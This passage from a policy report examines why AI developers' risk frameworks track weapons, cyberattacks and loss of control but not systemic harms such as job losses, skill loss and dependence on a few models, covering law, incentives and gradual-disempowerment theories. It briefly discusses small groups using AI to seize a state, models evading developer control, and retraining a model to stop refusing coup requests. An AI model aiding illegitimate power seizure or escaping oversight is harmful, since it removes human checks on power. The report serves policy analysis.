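- which data centres and cloud companies it shares with its rivals
- how often its models repeat other companies' mistakes

The last of these is fairly easy to measure. Kim and colleagues point out that the benchmark results people already collect on individual models are enough, and encourage public leaderboard organisers to track the correlations continuously.

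The share of critical uses is harder to report. A developer knows its own sales but not its competitors', so it can't calculate its share of hospital use. It may not even know every hospital that uses its model, because some buy it through another company's software. A detailed public list of these users would also help attackers choose a target. Developers could instead report their figures confidentially to a regulator, which could add them up for the whole sector.

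### The conflict of interest

Developers have good commercial reasons to prevent outages, since customers leave an unreliable service. They have much less reason to make switching easy. A hospital is safer if it can move to a rival's model within an hour, but it could then also move whenever a rival charges less. Developers also have little commercial reason to sell less, which is the direct remedy if one company's share of critical uses is too high.

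A market-share threshold would take effect just when a developer was doing best, and acting on it could mean giving up business, which safeguards against weapons risks rarely require. Publishing its market share could also give competition authorities evidence. Customers are unlikely to demand a threshold either, because if many systems that rely on the same model failed together, much of the harm would fall on patients and others who never chose the supplier.

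A developer might reply that if its market share shrank, less careful rivals would gain share. That could be true, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for not pausing alone. But any company can say this about its rivals, and a company that benefits from the argument has a conflict of interest in judging it.

A developer can reduce some of these risks without losing market share by releasing an update to a tenth of its customers first, keeping the previous version running and spreading its service over separate data centres. These measures would have helped with many outages and bad updates, and a framework could require them. They would do little about an error that the old and new versions share.

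### The case for letting others handle it

Concentration also has advantages for safety. A regulator can inspect three companies more thoroughly than three hundred, and when one of the three corrects a dangerous fault, most users get the correction. Companies with fewer rivals may also feel less pressure to release models early. But *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes a scenario in which monopoly profits let the leading firms build more powerful models sooner, before anyone has made them safe.

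Financial regulators already deal with dependence on technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical services. Supervisors can use the registers to identify suppliers that the whole sector depends on, and then oversee those suppliers directly. Health authorities could copy this method, which doesn't rely on developers to report their own dominance because the information comes from customers.

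In the registers, however, a bank with contracts for two models looks well protected even if both would misjudge the same loans. Competition law is less suited to the problem because it mostly restrains mergers and the abuse of a strong position. A company that wins 60% of hospitals with a better product has usually done nothing illegal, even though the hospitals now depend on it.

### AI as a means of seizing power

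Bengio also argues that concentration could give a few companies or governments the power to use widely adopted models for manipulation, censorship and control. In an extreme case, a small group could use AI to take over a state. Such groups have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks, who can refuse to take part, and AI that did these jobs might remove this check.

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act like one of those people and to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic counts a takeover by itself or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. It judges legitimacy by such things as fair process, accountability and openness, so a company's growth from selling a popular model would not normally count as illegitimate.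 The constitution therefore does not address ordinary dependence on a few models.

Critics doubt that a company can restrain itself in this way. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, argues that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense, and quotes the company's statement that some specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution". *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on the history of political constitutions, which have worked by dividing power among bodies that can check one another. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains the model on it and can revise it, so there is little division of power.

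None of the 12 developers' frameworks has a tracked category for a small group seizing power. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, given the company's concern about the global balance of power. A developer could test for part of the danger by asking a model to help rig an election or plan a coup and counting how often it refuses. The result would apply only to the version tested, and people who control a company's models could train another version that did not refuse.

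## Why systemic risks rarely become tracked categories

None of the 12 developers' frameworks has a tracked category for job losses, fading skills or dependence on a few models. Most developers track weapons and cyberattacks, and a few track manipulation. The cases so far suggest five possible reasons for the difference. A developer may be unable to test a single model for the risk, or unable to reduce the risk alone. The harm may build up slowly, the law may not mention it, and the developer may lose business by tracking it.

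### Nine risks compared

The table shows how these reasons apply to nine risks. "The law" means California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code counts as naming a risk only if every company that signs it must assess that risk. The column on business shows how much safeguards would get in the way of ordinary paying customers.

| Risk | Can a developer test one model for it? | Is the harm sudden? | Can one developer reduce it alone? | Does the law name it? | Would tracking cost business? | Do developers track it? |
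|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Both | Little | Nearly all |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Both | Some | Most |
| Loss of control | Partly | Possibly | Partly | Both | Some | Most, under several names |
| Manipulation | Yes, in conversation | Rarely | Partly | The Code only | Little | A few; OpenAI stopped |
| Discrimination | Yes | Rarely | Largely | Neither | Little | Cohere, barely |
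| Emotional reliance | Yes | No | Largely | Neither | Some | No |
| Loss of skills | No | No | No | Neither | Some | No |
| Job losses | Partly | No | No | Neither | A great deal | No |
| Dependence on a few models | No | Sometimes | Partly | Neither | A great deal | No |

These entries are rough judgements, and other people would fill in some of them differently. The table has only nine cases, chosen because they differ in interesting ways, while five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. The reasons also overlap, since a harm that builds up slowly across thousands of firms is usually hard to test for and hard for one company to reduce. A single case can therefore count against one of these reasons, but the table cannot prove that any of them is the cause.

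### Which explanations fit

The risks at the bottom of the table are hard to test for, which could explain why developers don't track them. A developer cannot learn from testing one model whether doctors will lose their skills or how many hospitals will come to depend on it. But difficulty of testing doesn't explain why other risks go untracked. OpenAI tests every new model for emotional reliance without tracking it, and a developer could easily test for discrimination with matched résumés.

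Developers also track some risks that they measure badly, if the danger seems grave enough. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so those tests are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they aren't strong evidence that it is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

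The speed of the harm better explains which risks companies track. All three of the most widely tracked risks could cause sudden harm, and most of the others could not. Manipulation is an exception, because Google tracks it while acknowledging that the harm develops relatively slowly. Dependence on a few models is another, because it goes untracked even though an outage can hit every customer at once. The explanation is also partly circular, because OpenAI and Meta only track harms that are sudden or beyond remedy, and speed doesn't explain why they chose that rule.

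Whether a developer can reduce a risk on its own explains little about which risks developers track. Nearly all of them track biological weapons, even though no company can stop a terrorist from using a rival's model. None tracks emotional reliance, which a company can greatly reduce by retraining its own chatbot.

Cost to the business could explain why developers rarely track job losses and dependence on a few models, risks they would also have a conflict of interest in judging. It does not explain why they rarely track discrimination, which a company could do cheaply and most customers would be glad to see reduced. The risks that developers do track can also be costly to address. Safeguards against cyberattacks can obstruct legitimate security researchers, and halting development would cost far more.

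Legal requirements are the explanation that best fits the table. Most developers track the three risks that both California and the EU name, they differ on whether to track the one that only the EU names, and few track any others. But the law cannot have produced the original list, because the first frameworks came before both sets of rules. It has probably helped more to keep that list in place.

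Severity, which is not in the table, helps explain why companies rarely track discrimination and emotional reliance, even though these are easier to test for and to reduce. Few people expect either of these to cause a disaster on the scale of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, each of which could kill thousands of people. The most plausible explanation combines several of these reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI began with dangers that could kill many people at once and that they could imagine testing for. Other companies copied them, and lawmakers then wrote mostly the same dangers into law.

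### The reasons developers give

Google DeepMind researchers have explained more fully than most why they set such risks aside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They divide the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks as those that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could prevent just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

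Allan Dafoe co-wrote the paper, and the definition is close to the test that he and Zwetsloot proposed in 2019. A diagram in the paper adds that "no single agent is at fault", which is what Rohin Shah, the first author, had expected people to think the word "structural" implied.

Their examples overlap heavily with the systemic risks in the Report. They include companions that draw people away from real relationships, growing inequality, a gradual loss of control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities, and a population that relies on one assistant for moral decisions. The paper leaves all of them for future work, for three main reasons:

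- Each problem tends to need its own remedy, so a single technical solution is unlikely.
- The remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. People may even need a political debate to settle what would count as a solution.
- The causes extend over such a long period that "in principle there is plenty of time" to counteract them.

The first two reasons are persuasive. A laboratory would have neither the expertise nor the authority to solve inequality. The argument about time is weaker, and it fits poorly with another part of the paper. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and set off runaway progress, which would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". A social problem that would once have taken 30 years to develop might then take five, and parliaments would not work any faster. Extra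 time is also useful only if somebody is watching the problem develop.

In the paper, Shah and colleagues, who are researchers at an AI developer, also cite the Report's interim edition, together with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for the kinds of misuse that deserve particular concern. When they list structural problems, they cite other authors but not the Report, although the interim edition had six sections on systemic risks.

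*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, selects risks by much the same criteria as OpenAI and Meta. The Forum adds that these risks typically come without adequate warning, so developers have to prepare in advance. It also argues that countries generally agree about these risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks from AI.

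Part of this argument holds for job losses. Nearly every government dislikes unemployment, but governments differ widely over what to do about it, and a company that sets one global threshold would have to take a side. The Forum's figure for severity, economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, is less of an obstacle. It is a tenth of OpenAI's level, and the earlier rough estimate of $13 billion a year in lost wages, derived from the American payroll study, is already not far below it.

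The Forum also describes "risk creep", a weakness relevant to every gradual harm. Under many frameworks, developers judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Suppose a company holds back any model that increases a danger by more than 10%. If 15 models in succession each increase it by 5%, none of them triggers the rule, but the danger roughly doubles. A developer can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed year, as Anthropic did with 2023 in its initial assessments. The Forum objects that a company doing this may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

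Anthropic faced that problem in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It gave three reasons: its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds, American politics had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve. As an example of the third reason, it quoted RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

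Anthropic kept risks in its policy even when it could not manage them alone. It described what the industry as a whole should do, and promised reports every three to six months that would address any gap between those recommendations and its own measures. It also began to publish nonbinding safety goals, and will openly grade its progress toward them. A developer could do all of this for a systemic risk. The need for collective action is therefore a poor reason to leave such a risk out of the policy, even though a developer can reasonably decline to promise a solution.

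### How the law fixes the short list

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the definition covers a foreseeable and material risk of a frontier model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios include a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government, as well as harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

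The words "single incident" exclude most systemic risks, including job losses, whatever their size. Suppose 200 hospitals rely on the same model, and over a year its bad advice kills one patient at each. That is about four times the law's figure for deaths, but the deaths result from 200 separate incidents. The shared fault would also have little in common with a weapon, a crime or an escape. A company may track more than the law requires, but its lawyers have no reason to ask it to.

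The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk (EU sense) much more broadly, to include significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention economic security, discrimination, disruption of critical sectors, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The example of the ten hospitals with one model fits this last description fairly well.

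The list of risks that every company has to address is much narrower. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, sorted the risks in the Act into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health such as weapons, and harmful discrimination. The Code also specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list leaves out discrimination, and manipulation covers only part of the damage that AI could do to democracy.

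The Code does allow companies to consider other risks. Its signatories must compile their own list of possible systemic risks (EU sense), starting from broad types in an appendix. These types include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A conscientious company could list job losses or dependence on a few models, since the types are not limited to weapons or crimes, and the Act treats risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

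Two features of the rules make this unlikely. The Act requires a systemic risk (EU sense) to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A company could argue that job losses don't meet this requirement because ordinary models, which anyone can buy, also displace workers. The procedure also gives companies a reason to keep their lists short. As the Georgetown research centre CSET describes it, a provider must analyse each risk it identifies, decide whether the level is acceptable, and repeat the process with further safeguards until it is. A company that identified job losses as a systemic risk would take on a duty it might be unable to fulfil. OpenAI's governance framework adds no others to the four specified categories.

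A company can follow this procedure without consulting the Report, although the Report is an obvious place to look for candidate risks. The Act's recitals refer to risks that "international approaches" have identified, but this cannot mean the Report, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the interim edition appeared that May. The clearest connection is Bengio, who was one of the independent experts the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. His role may help explain why the Code's four risks all have counterparts in the Report, but the developers' own frameworks would explain it equally well.

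Anthropic says it hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation. The legal duties that followed improve safety, but they also preserve the set of risks that a few companies chose in 2023, when chatbots were the main product.

### The case for wider tracking

Researchers who study AI's effects on society list many more risks than the frameworks do. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk (in the EU sense) and 50 sources of such risk, drawn from 86 documents selected from 1,781 screened in a search of academic databases. Only three of the categories (control, security and warfare) closely match what most developers track. The other ten include the economy, the environment, democracy, concentrated power and harm to animals. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of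 the Report's 2026 edition, co-wrote the paper.

The taxonomy lists risks that academics have written about. Uuk and colleagues say they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, and they list them alphabetically to avoid ranking them, so a developer could not use the taxonomy to decide which of the 13 to track first. They also observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate. A framework designed to detect sudden harm from one model will therefore miss most of them, even if the company applies it carefully.

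Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that gradual harm could end in catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disables humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

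Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set around 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance and fabricated media have destroyed trust, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe what their governments tell them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

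The story is speculative, but it suggests a practical weakness in short lists of tracked risks. A developer with a cyberattack threshold would be tracking the event that starts the collapse, but not the unemployment and distrust that turn a severe but brief crisis into the end of a civilisation. The severity of a tracked risk can therefore depend on risks that nobody tracks, and a threshold that was safe when society was resilient may be too high once it becomes fragile.

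In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual loss of human influence that could happen without a final catastrophe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot function without human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly content.

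If AI did most of the work, states and companies would depend less on people. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, as some oil-rich states do now. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and passed every alignment test, because the danger comes from competition between owners. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

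In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that both theories treat society as passive. The theories include feedback that makes the harm worse, such as the use of economic power to gain political influence, but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins a sound bank, and fear of mass unemployment could likewise provoke a political upheaval before AI had replaced many workers.

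This is a fair criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which people are mostly passive. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that they might fail because pressure in one area spreads to the others. Neither side has much evidence yet. Jedlička's point could strengthen the case for tracking, since people can push back against a gradual change more effectively if somebody publishes reliable figures on it.

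### The case for public institutions

Even if gradual harms are serious, AI companies may be the wrong organisations to manage them. The 2026 edition of the Report discusses this under societal resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm. Since safeguards on models will sometimes fail, Bengio and colleagues describe measures outside AI companies, such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. Governments, hospitals and schools would have to carry out most of these measures.

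In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to transform society, but believe the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the models' abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years, so much depends on whether regulators can find safe ways to test drugs faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to rely on developers to withhold them.

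If this is right, a capability threshold measures the wrong thing for most systemic risks. The same model could cause mass redundancies in a country with weak labour laws but shorten the working week in another. Public bodies can observe that difference and have the legal authority to act on it. Unlike AI companies, they also answer to voters, at least in democracies.

But Kapoor and colleagues do not think existing institutions are ready. They want serious reforms and criticise people who treat today's organisations and professions as fixed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a state supports displaced workers with money from AI companies, those workers become dependent on the state while losing their economic influence over it. AI may be changing the institution that is supposed to contain the harm, so somebody outside that institution also needs to see the evidence.

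Kasirzadeh's proposal gives developers a smaller role than one might expect. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and a separate network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. Financial regulators already look for systemic risk in roughly this way. Someone who strongly believes in accumulative risk can therefore prefer public monitoring to adding a category to a company's framework.

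Detecting a systemic risk early requires data from both developers and governments. Developers know what people ask of their models and how that changes from month to month, while governments know who has lost a job or closed a business. The best way to divide the work is probably for each to monitor what it already has data on.

### Indicators that developers could report together

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators of human influence for several parts of society:

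| Area | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services |

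Developers could supply part of this information in a common format. For example, each could report how many hours of work in each occupation its customers had fully handed over to its models, and a national statistics office could add up the figures and compare them with payroll records. This would solve the problem of companies each staying below a limit that they exceed together. It would also mean that no single company had to report a figure that made it look worse than its rivals.

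But the indicators would be hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. For example, if labour's share of the economy falls from 60% to 50% while the economy grows by half, workers as a group earn 25% more than before. If the share falls by the same amount without any growth, they earn about 17% less. Most people would welcome the first outcome and fear the second, but Kulveit and colleagues would worry about both, because workers' relative influence declines either way.

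The complexity of legislation is an even weaker measure, since laws were becoming longer well before anyone used AI to draft them. Other indicators depend on what companies choose to count. Developers might disagree, for example, about whether a customer has handed over a task if a person skims the result. Developers would also have no usage records for models that people download and run privately, so the totals could fall while the use of AI grew.

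A set of indicators also lacks a commitment to respond, which is the second half of a tracked category. Kasirzadeh asks for thresholds that would warn of approaching collapse but leaves setting them to later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the open questions. Even with a threshold, a government would probably have to decide which companies should slow down, because competitors who agreed on this among themselves could break competition law.

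A commitment to explain would be easier to agree on. If an indicator passed a level that a public body had set in advance, every developer above a certain size would have to publish, within say three months, what its own data showed about the cause and what it planned to do. Companies could give evasive answers, and the rule would not stop any release. But it would apply even when no single model was to blame, and nobody would have to prove a catastrophe first.
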